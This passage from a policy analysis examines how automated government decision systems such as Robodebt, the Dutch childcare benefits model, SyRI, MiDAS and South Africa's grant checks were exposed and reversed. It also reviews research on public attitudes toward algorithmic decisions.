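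SBS News puts the total cost of the scheme at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so much of it seems to be money the government was never entitled to. Clarke estimates that the actual cost of running the scheme probably exceeded A$750 million.

### What the Dutch software did, and what the law and officials did

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, then works out at the end of the year what they were entitled to. In 2013, politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud after news reports that a Bulgarian gang had been collecting Dutch benefits.

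That year the authority began using a model that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International later found that they were not told why an application had scored high. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, which was unnecessary because entitlement depends on lawful residence. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

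But the model only helped to choose whom to check. It didn't calculate the debts, and many parents got into trouble without its involvement. A special fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and could stop the benefits of every parent who used an agency it suspected. In 2014 it did this to several hundred families who used an agency in Eindhoven. Officials also used nationality in some of their own searches for organised fraud, so removing nationality from the model would not have solved the problem.

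The debts were large because of how the authority interpreted the law. A parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the entire allowance. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 a year and the allowance covered €10,000, a parent who could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000 had to repay the full €10,000. A proportional rule would have reclaimed about €167, or one sixtieth of the allowance, because the unproven €200 was one sixtieth of the costs. The authority could reclaim allowances from several years, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

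Officials then refused normal instalment plans to parents they believed had acted with intent or gross negligence. They often had little evidence for this beyond the size of the debt. Parents who asked what they had done wrong could wait years for their own files.

The law and the officials seem to have done more of the damage than the algorithm. The authority would still have bankrupted parents over missing receipts without the model, though it might have picked different parents. If penalties had been proportional, the model would still have discriminated, but most of the people it selected would have faced a small bill. Calling this an "algorithm scandal" is therefore misleading, although the model helped direct a ruinous penalty at people without Dutch citizenship.

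### From an ombudsman's report to a government's resignation

In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the Eindhoven parents. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018, while two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for documents.

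In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading it had upheld for years. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, judges and Parliament. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, complained that no minister had faced any sanction over Robodebt, while the Dutch government had stepped down. But stepping down was a lighter sanction than it sounds, because an election was due two months later anyway, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he remained in office.

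About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023. According to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the compensation agency had assessed nearly all the applications by the end of 2025. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. In its answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch upper house, the government reported that about 60% had received exactly that amount after their assessment. The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was more than €1.7 billion, which implies at least 42,000 recognised victims.

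A flat minimum spares most parents from documenting their losses, but it will be too much for some and too little for others. In July 2026, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) answered MPs' questions about press reports of possible overcompensation. Parents with larger losses, such as damage to their health, have to make a further claim, and most of those claims go to a foundation. *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026) reported in September that the foundation closes about 300 cases a month and needs to close at least 675.

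Palmen, who wrote the ignored memo, is the minister responsible for speeding this up. The government wants to finish paying by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that date, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Money can't compensate for some of the harms. The authorities took children from some affected families into care, and 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) contains a ministerial letter from September on what the government is doing for them.

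### SyRI, a system stopped without a list of victims

While the childcare scandal was coming to light, a Dutch court stopped a separate system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). A 2014 law let municipalities and national agencies pool their data on a chosen area, including records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts. Software replaced people's names with codes and compared the records with a secret risk model. If a record matched, the ministry's analysts restored the person's identity, reviewed the case, and could issue a risk report identifying the person as worth investigating for fraud. The report did not by itself cut anyone's benefits.

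Municipalities used SyRI in only a few places, mostly poor neighbourhoods. Privacy groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state over it in March 2018 and ran a publicity campaign alongside the case. In 2019, Dutch newspapers reported that SyRI had not uncovered any fraud. Residents and the union protested in Rotterdam, where the mayor stopped the local project that year.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so nobody could check whether the model discriminated, and people could not tell whether they had been flagged. The government did not appeal.

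The SyRI claimants could challenge the whole law at once, partly because Dutch courts let organisations sue in the public interest, and they did not have to show that the software had got anyone's case wrong. Masterton and Amato had to bring their own debts to court, after other people had been paying theirs for years. The SyRI challenge also came before the system had grown large. Nobody has established how many people SyRI harmed, and there has been no compensation scheme, which makes a case like this much cheaper for a government to lose.

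### MiDAS and the automatic finding of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' records and treated many mismatches as possible fraud. It created some of the mismatches itself by repeating Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale, spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter, including weeks when the person had been out of work.

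MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire, usually through an online account that they had little reason to check once they had stopped claiming. One question asked whether they had intentionally provided false information to get benefits. Claimants had ten days to reply, and if they didn't, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

Robodebt generated debt notices. MiDAS generated fraud findings as well, and the penalty for fraud was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repaying it. Someone accused of fraud over US$2,000 therefore owed US$10,000, plus 12% annual interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds, so some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their refund.

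Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that August. Its later review of past decisions showed that it had falsely accused people of fraud about 44,000 times. The software alone had made 40,195 fraud findings, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

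Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't treat the difference between 85% and 44% as the exact benefit of human review. But even with a person involved, 44% of fraud findings were wrong. Both percentages cover only people the agency had already found guilty, so they don't measure how often it handled ordinary claims correctly.

By August 2017 the state had refunded about US$21 million. In another lawsuit, started in 2015, Grant Bauserman and other claimants sought damages for the harm the accusations had caused them. The state argued first that they had sued too late and then that they could not claim damages from it. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in 2022. The state agreed to pay US$20 million that October.

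### Why it took so long

None of the four systems faced mass demonstrations, so the protest clock is of little use here. The times below use the other two clocks. The Dutch childcare figure measures the time until the court ruling against the all-or-nothing rule, because the authority kept the risk model until 2020.

| System | First harm | Public exposure | Reversal | From harm | From exposure |
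|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 or earlier | August 2017 | October 2019 | at least 6 years | 2 years 2 months |
| SyRI | not established | March 2018 | February 2020 | unknown | 1 year 11 months |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015 | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months | 4 months |

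Part of the delay came before outsiders noticed a pattern. The debts arrived separately and Robodebt's notices did not explain the calculation, so victims could not easily tell that the same mistake had affected them all. Those who noticed tended to be people who saw many cases, such as Wilkie's constituency staff and, in Eindhoven, Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband owned the childminding agency.

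Shame also kept people quiet. Hundreds of people filed objections to the 2021 Robodebt settlement, and the Federal Court noted that many described the hurt of being wrongly branded "welfare cheats". Politicians had encouraged this stigma. Scott Morrison, the minister who approved Robodebt's development, had promised in 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the royal commission later heard that welfare fraud was minuscule. Going on television was much riskier for someone the government had just called a cheat than for a pupil with a bad grade in 2020, who could expect sympathy.

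The reversed burden of proof made the systems look more accurate than they were. When people could not find an old payslip, or never opened the letter, the agency recorded a valid debt. Many then paid, which looked like an admission that they owed the money. An agency that measured its errors by successful appeals would have found few, and would most likely have missed the errors affecting people least able to appeal.

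These reasons better explain why the errors took so long to discover than why governments took so long to respond. The Australian government had read about the errors in every major newspaper by January 2017, but it kept the scheme running for almost three more years. Officials had also misled the ombudsman by then, so reversing course would have exposed them as well as the scheme.

Money is probably the more important reason. In England, the government could award the teachers' grades in 2020 and leave universities to deal with much of the cost. Welfare agencies could also have gone back to checking files by hand, but that would have required more staff and removed savings already included in the budget. The Dutch fraud team was likewise supposed to recover enough money to cover its own costs. In Michigan, the fund that received the unemployment agency's penalties and interest grew from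 about US$3 million in 2011 to more than US$150 million in 2016.

So a fallback seems to speed up a reversal only when decision-makers can afford to use it. MiDAS is a partial exception, since the agency dropped automatic findings within four months of the lawsuit despite the income. It could do so without admitting anything about its earlier fraud findings, which took much longer to review.

### Whether these were revolts at all

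Robodebt provoked something close to a public revolt. Tens of thousands of people rejected their debts at about the same time, and the story dominated the news for weeks. Ministers had to answer for the system, but they defended it and it survived. By early 2017 many recipients no longer considered it legitimate, but ministers could still defend it in public until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General told them that the debts had no legal basis.

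The word "revolt" fits the other cases less well. SyRI's opponents ran a campaign, but most Dutch people had probably never heard of the system when the court struck it down. Lawyers, a union and a few reporters did most of the early work on MiDAS. The Dutch childcare scandal eventually angered the whole country, largely because journalists and two stubborn MPs had spent years uncovering the facts.

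Anger may have mattered more for the compensation that came afterwards. The Dutch government announced the €30,000 minimum in December 2020, within days of the parliamentary report and three months before an election. Australia's Labor Party promised a royal commission before it won the 2022 election, and the second settlement probably would not have happened without that commission's evidence. In both countries, though, the outcry that led to compensation came after an official body had established that the victims were right.

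The courts did not protect everyone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, and several official inquiries, failed to stop the scheme. In the Netherlands, the Council of State told parents for years that the law required them to repay everything. In 2021 its judges published a review of their own conduct and admitted that they had held that position for too long.

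## What two collections of cancelled systems show about triggers and speed

Famous cases such as Robodebt and the 2020 exam grades are a poor guide to what usually happens. Two research teams have looked more widely, collecting dozens of systems that were cancelled or campaigned against.

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. In 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners in these countries for examples, and searched news reports and government documents by keyword. They found 61 cases and studied 12 in depth, interviewing 23 people.

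Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, also included systems that had survived calls to abolish them. They searched three public databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and ran extra searches by country because their early results were mostly American and European. They then chose 40 cases from many fields with enough documentation to study. Organisations had abandoned 24 of these systems. The collection is broader than the usual meaning of an automated decision system because it includes some company products, such as Zoom's virtual backgrounds, that don't really make decisions about people.

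### What stopped the 61 systems

Governments stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases are bans or moratoriums, mostly on police facial recognition, that came before any known use. Redden and colleagues warn that some of those police forces may have already tried the technology.

They find it encouraging that about half of the systems never got past a pilot, and see it as a sign that officials were careful. That reading seems too generous, because 18 of those 30 cases are bans, and city councils often passed them only after years of campaigning. Excluding the bans, governments had already used 31 of the remaining 43 systems, nearly three-quarters, on real people before stopping them.

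The researchers also recorded what contributed to each decision:

| Recorded factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
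| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Withdrawal by the company selling the system | 3 |

These add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so the factors overlap heavily. Doubts about effectiveness are the most common, but that doesn't mean officials usually developed them unprompted. An agency may start checking its error rate only after a journalist calls. "It didn't work well enough" is also a comfortable reason to give in public, because it lets officials avoid the question of whether the agency should have built the system.

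Still, some agencies seem to have changed their minds quietly. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out the predictive policing system PRECOBS for about four years, asked outsiders to evaluate it, and decided not to continue. Most of the 61 cancellations in this collection happened without a public revolt. The researchers recorded no civil society criticism or protest in 35 of them. The other 26 include cases where an organisation merely published a critical report, so the number of public revolts must be smaller than 26, perhaps much smaller.

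The figure for legal action combines ten court challenges with nine council votes to ban a technology. Eight of the court challenges succeeded, one was still awaiting a decision, and in the other the government stopped the system before the hearing. The absence of defeats is weak evidence that suing works, because the list includes only cancelled systems and a government that wins in court usually keeps its system.

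Redden and colleagues give start and end dates for twelve of the systems in their case studies. The projects lasted a median of about four years, ranging from one year for a Danish child-welfare model to eleven for a policing tool in Los Angeles. Because these periods include planning and pilots, they don't show how long governments held out against criticism.

### From discovery to "death"

Johnson and colleagues sort the events in each of their cases into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A case can skip phases or go back to earlier ones. Pittsburgh's experiment with predictive policing went through all six roughly in order.

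The city began the pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017 without telling the public. People discovered it in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper. Students at the university then filed records requests and found that nobody had meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods involved. In June 2020 the students spread the word through online teach-ins and a petition with 3,600 signatures. The city answered that the pilot had ended, and in September the council voted to ban predictive policing permanently.

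It's hard to say how much the petition achieved, because the campaign took off during the mass protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, which had nothing to do with software. The students had their evidence and argument ready when policing suddenly became the main subject in American politics, and they might have achieved nothing in a calmer year.

In-person demonstrations were rare across the 40 cases, and all opposed systems meant for a particular place. For example, residents of a Brooklyn apartment complex protested outside their homes against their landlord's plan for facial recognition. When a system's users were spread out, critics mostly used social media.

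The last phase, death, covers what happens after an organisation abandons a system. The organisation usually doesn't revisit the system's past decisions. Johnson and colleagues found only a few exceptions, such as the British exam grades, and most organisations also paid no compensation.

The software can also survive. PredPol, a company that grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local activist group, argued that the software sent police disproportionately into Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and pressed the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general to review it. The review found a range of problems, and the department stopped using the software in 2019 or 2020 (the two collections give different dates).

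PredPol then renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Palo Alto had dropped the software too, but records requests showed that dozens of other American cities had contracts, many previously undisclosed. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property, and it was still maintaining versions of the software when Johnson and colleagues wrote. They count PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer gave it up, which is an odd use of the word when other cities kept the software.

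### Why some systems fell faster

Johnson and colleagues compared the systems that organisations dropped within days with those that took months or years, and came up with seven factors that seem to matter:

- whether the people affected use the system themselves or are only its subjects
- what its owner hopes to gain from it
- how many other processes depend on it
- whether the public knows that it exists and how it came about
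- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- how willing lawmakers and regulators are to act, and who is liable for the harm

Oregon is their best example of visibility. For four years the state's human services department had been piloting a tool that helped staff screen calls about possible child abuse. In April 2022 the Associated Press published a story on racial disparities in such tools, and Senator Ron Wyden immediately contacted the department with questions. Two weeks after the story, the department decided to stop using the tool.

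The decision was also easy to carry out. Staff could presumably keep screening calls without a score, and as far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, the state didn't reopen any closed investigations. That may be why the press story had an effect so quickly.

The stakes were much higher in Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care people got under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Many disabled people lost a large part of their care. Nobody in the state government could explain one person's cut to them, and that person wrote to ask officials to turn the algorithm off and let human assessors decide again.

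That took three years and a state court ruling. Officials then had to scramble to organise human assessments, because the state had let its fallback decay while it relied on the software. A later settlement paid US$460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others who had lost care got nothing. interRAI, which developed the algorithm, didn't have to contribute.

In a similar case in Idaho, the state used an algorithm to set individual care budgets for people with disabilities. A class action forced the state to reveal how the algorithm worked. The court found the budgets arbitrary and unconstitutional, and the settlement guaranteed people their original amounts. The lawsuit took several years, 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than US$40,000 for experts.

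Johnson and colleagues conclude that courts are much slower than a voluntary decision. That's true of their cases, but the comparison is a bit unfair to the courts, because agencies that give in easily never end up there. Judges mostly see agencies that have already refused to give in. Oregon and Arkansas also differed in how much money was involved, not just in how their systems ended.

Missouri makes a better comparison with Arkansas because its planned algorithm also concerned home care. Missouri published its plan and asked for comments before using the algorithm. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses filled in the new assessment for 1,200 patients, and outside researchers found that many people would lose care. Johnson and colleagues report that the state abandoned the algorithm before it could hurt anyone. The two states may differ in many other ways, but this is decent evidence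 that early notice helps.

The evidence on users and subjects is weaker. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products fell faster than systems that governments used on people. One of the quickest was Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating disorder charity. An activist posted screenshots of Tessa advising her to count calories, a charity executive accused her of lying, and two days later the charity announced that it would shut it down. Jordan's Takaful programme, which uses an algorithm to choose families for cash assistance, started in 2019. Officials changed the algorithm after complaints but were still using it when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

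But the 2020 grading model lasted four days even though English pupils were its subjects rather than its users. Visibility seems to have mattered more there, though Robodebt showed that it doesn't guarantee speed either. The seven factors look like sensible guesses, and at least one good case supports each. Johnson and colleagues write that highly visible cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, but this is their impression of 40 hand-picked cases, and they ran no statistical test.

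### Why cancellations can't tell us the odds

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 automated decision systems. Each government has cancelled 60 of them, half after protests. The numbers below are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, then cancelled | 30 | 30 |
| Protest, still running | 30 | 570 |
| No protest, cancelled | 30 | 30 |
| No protest, still running | 910 | 370 |
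| Chance of cancellation with protest | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of cancellation without protest | 3.2% | 7.5% |

In Country A, the government cancels half of the systems that people protest against. In Country B, it cancels only one in 20, a slightly lower rate than for systems nobody has protested against. A researcher who collects only the cancelled systems finds 60 in each country, 30 of them with protests. To tell the countries apart, the researcher also has to count the systems that are still running, and hardly any government publishes a full list of those.

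The main limit of the study by Redden and colleagues is that it covers only cancelled systems. They also acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that patterns are hard to establish without public registers. Johnson and colleagues do better by including 16 systems that survived. But their 24 cancellations out of 40 cases don't show that campaigns succeed 60% of the time, because they chose cases with plenty of public material, which left out campaigns nobody wrote about. They also have almost nothing on systems that ran for years without upsetting anyone.

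The average time to cancellation will also be too short if we count only the systems that ended. It would include PredPol's contract in Los Angeles but leave out Takaful, which hasn't ended.

Language narrows the sample further. Johnson and colleagues searched in English and think they probably missed cases elsewhere. In the other collection, 50 of the 61 systems come from North America, Britain, Australia or New Zealand. The two lists also share several cases, including PredPol, Pittsburgh and SyRI, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence.

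Finally, both teams relied heavily on what organisations and journalists had said in public. Few owners explained why they dropped a system, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts was sometimes an unstated reason. Published accounts can also be wrong. Johnson and colleagues write that the Dutch court stopped an algorithm that had falsely flagged thousands of poor residents for fraud, but the ruling was about SyRI, for which nobody has established such a number. They seem to have mixed up that case with the childcare benefits scandal.

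The collections still show that a press story can end a four-year pilot in two weeks and that a cancelled product can continue under another name, but they provide no basis for estimating a campaign's chances in another city.

### South Africa's grant checks

Newer cases offer a partial check, since neither team could have picked them for their outcomes. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no other income. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software looked for income in their bank accounts and in government databases, and its decision was often final. According to Wits University, the software could treat any bank deposit as income, even if the money was a loan or belonged to somebody else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions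 of rand.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. The High Court ruled for them on 23 January 2025, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). The court ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time.

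*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the applicants said the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals by rejected claimants had failed. These are one side's figures, but if the error rate is even close to 33%, the appeals corrected almost none of the errors. The rarity of successful appeals would then be as misleading here as it was with Robodebt.

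The Treasury told the judges that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons's *South Africa* (2026). That cost comes mostly from paying a bigger grant to more people, and much less from software. So the dispute is at least as much about the budget as about automation, which helps explain why the government has fought for so long.

The judges had still not ruled by 25 November. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people now receive the grant, and that the Treasury insisted on delaying a planned permanent replacement until the court rules.

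This fits the older cases on money and on the slowness of courts, but it fits less well with the idea that public knowledge speeds things up. Everybody who applied for the grant knew they were dealing with an online system, and millions had a reason to object to it.

### Britain's digital ID plan

In September 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that every employee would need a digital identity document to prove their right to work. The UK Parliament petition *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* collected 2,984,193 signatures, the second-largest total on record. The government replied on 2 October that it would go ahead.

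By mid-January 2026, less than four months after the announcement, the government had dropped the requirement to hold the ID. Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) notes that ministers still insisted on compulsory digital right-to-work checks, so the retreat was only partial. In July, Andy Burnham replaced Starmer and scrapped the whole scheme.

The plan wasn't an automated decision system, so the protest against it shouldn't count as the biggest revolt of all or as proof that protest works. An identity document shows who somebody is, but it doesn't decide what they get. Nobody had lost anything yet, either, and people could go on using passports and driving licences, which gave the government a perfect fallback.

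The change of prime minister also mattered a lot. Dunlop and Rutter's *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising* recalls that Burnham had voiced doubts within days of the launch. Cost gave him another reason to drop the scheme. The official budget watchdog had estimated it at about £1.8 billion over three years, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026), and Burnham's spokesperson promised to spend the money on issues such as the cost of living. Some of that saving may not be real, since SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) mentions doubts about whether anyone had ever fully allocated the funds.

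Public anger was probably the main cause of the January concession, since Starmer was still in charge and had strong reasons to stand firm. Its role in July is much less clear, because a new leader who had always disliked the plan might have dropped it after a far smaller petition. Pittsburgh's council, for example, banned predictive policing after a petition with 3,600 names.

### The main episodes on three clocks

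The table below compares the episodes. For Oregon and Los Angeles, nobody knows when the first harm occurred, so the table gives the whole time the system was in use instead. The UK digital ID plan and Boston's timetable never took effect, so they have no first harm to count from.

The fastest reversals after exposure were in England, Boston and Oregon, where stopping required little money from officials' own budgets. Governments usually kept their systems for years when a reversal meant paying more in benefits or giving up expected savings, though MiDAS was again a partial exception.

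| Episode | From first harm | From public exposure | From mass protest | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | 4 days | 4 days | 1 day | Regulator and minister |
| Boston school times | never took effect | about 2 weeks | under 2 weeks | Superintendent |
| Oregon child-welfare tool | up to 4 years | 2 weeks | no mass protest | Agency, after a press story |
| MiDAS | 1 year 10 months | 4 months | no mass protest | Agency, during a lawsuit |
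| UK digital ID | never took effect | about 10 months | about 10 months (petition) | New prime minister |
| SyRI | unknown | 1 year 11 months | no mass protest | Court |
| Dutch childcare benefits | at least 6 years | 2 years 2 months | no mass protest before the reversal | Court |
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | 2 years 11 months | no mass demonstrations | Government, during a lawsuit |
| Arkansas care hours | about 3 years | not established | no mass protest recorded | Court |
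| Idaho care budgets | several years | not established | no mass protest recorded | Court and settlement |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | up to 8–11 years | not established | not established | Police department, after a review |
| South Africa's grant checks | over 4 years 7 months | over 3 years 4 months | not established | Unresolved in November 2026 |

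## Experiments and surveys on why people reject automated decisions

The revolt over England's exam grades had several possible causes, and we can't determine from one case which of them mattered. Experiments can separate such causes. Researchers give randomly chosen groups versions of a short story, called a vignette, that differ in one detail, such as whether "an algorithm" or "a person" made the decision.

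Many of these researchers report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In experiments and surveys, people tend to find automated decisions less fair than human ones, but they are often less outraged when software discriminates than when a person does.

### A budget set by politicians, software or both

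In April 2019, Starke and Lünich showed 572 people in Germany a short text about the EU's annual budget, with a pie chart of how the EU spends the money (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, 2020). One group read that EU politicians decide the budget, another that an AI system would decide it alone, and a third that politicians would pass a budget the system had suggested. All three groups saw the same chart.

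Participants then rated the arrangement on five-point scales that roughly match the three sources of legitimacy. They said whether people like them had a say (input), whether the process was fair and appropriate (throughput), and whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether they accepted it (output).

Software alone got the lowest score on every measure. It scored about 0.5 points lower than politicians alone on having a say, and about 0.35 lower on both the process and acceptance of the budget. Starke and Lünich had expected participants to think software would be better at achieving the budget's goals, but participants rated it slightly worse, at 3.15 against 3.37. The mixed arrangement scored about a quarter of a point lower than politicians alone on having a say and about the same on the other measures.

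Since the budget was identical, people partly judged the result by who produced it. That fits Schmidt's claim that losing one kind of legitimacy affects the others. The effects were small, though, and even the politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on giving people a say. The participants were unpaid volunteers from a research panel, and 59% had higher education. Nobody plans to let software set the EU's budget, and people might react very differently to a cut in their own benefits.

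### Being judged by numbers

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* that people rated an algorithm's decisions about employees as less fair than identical decisions by a human. Employees also reported less commitment to their organisation when an algorithm evaluated them.

Newman and colleagues attribute this to a feeling of being reduced to numbers, which has two parts. Quantification leaves out whatever is hard to count, such as a nurse's patience with a frightened child. Decontextualisation ignores circumstances, so a salesperson whose district has just lost its biggest employer looks like a bad salesperson.

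Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found something similar in four studies of recruitment. People acting as job applicants thought a process run by an algorithm was less fair than one run by humans, whether or not the humans had help from an algorithm.

This helps explain why removing bias or improving accuracy may not satisfy people. For example, the assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems wasn't biased and gave a correct answer.

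### One failure and the next system

People also hold one system's failure against other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, who were told about a mistake in one place and asked how likely a similar mistake was somewhere else.

In one story, based on the Arkansas home-care cuts, a disabled woman's care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm made the cut, and half read that a person did. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). The gap was about the same in a sample matched to the American population and in one of people who worked or had trained in technology.

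Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see all algorithms as alike. In one experiment, they told participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. The gap almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). It also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision in the second state, though MiDAS suggests that such a person may not catch many errors. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference.

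Everyone read about a failure, so we don't know what people thought of algorithms beforehand, and part of the gap may be distrust they already had. The experiment about contractors suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted there too.

Generalising isn't always a mistake, either. Australia and Michigan built their systems separately and made the same averaging mistake.

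A failure could also discourage people from claiming benefits. In one experiment, 201 parents and expectant parents read that another state had miscalculated cash assistance for families, then said whether they would apply in their own state if they needed it. On a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning less likely to apply, the average was 3.97 if an algorithm did the calculations and 2.93 if a person did (d = 0.55). If real claimants behave like this, some of the damage never leads to a complaint, because the people who most distrust the system don't apply. But the question was hypothetical, and parents who can't pay the rent will probably apply whether an algorithm or a person does the calculations.

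In another experiment, 200 people read about failures in monitoring child abuse in one place, then rated how much they would trust a police department elsewhere. The average rating was 2.52 out of 7 if that department used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person, a large difference (d = 1.13). However, these ratings were immediate reactions to a short text. To measure how Robodebt or the Dutch childcare scandal affected trust in government, researchers would need answers from the same people before and after the scandal. They would also have to separate its effect from that of the pandemic, which began while both governments were still dealing with the consequences.

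### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people can be less outraged by discrimination when software is responsible than when a person is. This makes revolts against automated decisions harder to explain.

Most of the eight studies used a version of the same story, in which a technology company hires almost no women because whoever screens the applications gives women lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener was an algorithm, and others read that it was a human resources specialist. In the main test, with 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human (d = 0.42).

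The difference in outrage seems to come from perceived motive. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for that belief.

The first 240 participants in this test showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Extending a test for this reason makes a false positive more likely, but they registered the extension in advance, and five further experiments found the same effect, ranging from d = 0.26 among 1,503 people in Britain to d = 0.80 in a small American sample. The effect also appeared among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, where it was strongest in those who said they knew most about AI.

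The results are less clear when people judge the company rather than the act. The table puts the main results from four of the experiments on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Human screener | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 |
| Outrage at the company's hiring practices, before hearing of any discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| The same, after hearing of it | 60 | 65 |
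| Negative judgement of the company | 60 | 54 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination (men only) | 67 | 49 |

Before anything had gone wrong, people were about twice as outraged at the company when it used an algorithm as when it used a human screener. News of the discrimination then raised outrage by 41 points for the algorithm, to 65, and by 49 points for the human screener, to 60. The difference between the final scores was not statistically significant.

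The finding about motive may not be stable. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so this is not a dispute between rival research groups. The results may differ because of how the stories were worded, or because people had heard more about biased AI by then.

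Tolerance of algorithms also varies with what they do. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes research in which people thought it fairer for an insurer to charge demographic groups different prices if an algorithm set them. Using an algorithm did not make surge pricing, or charging poorer customers less, seem fairer.

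### Why some systems provoked revolts anyway

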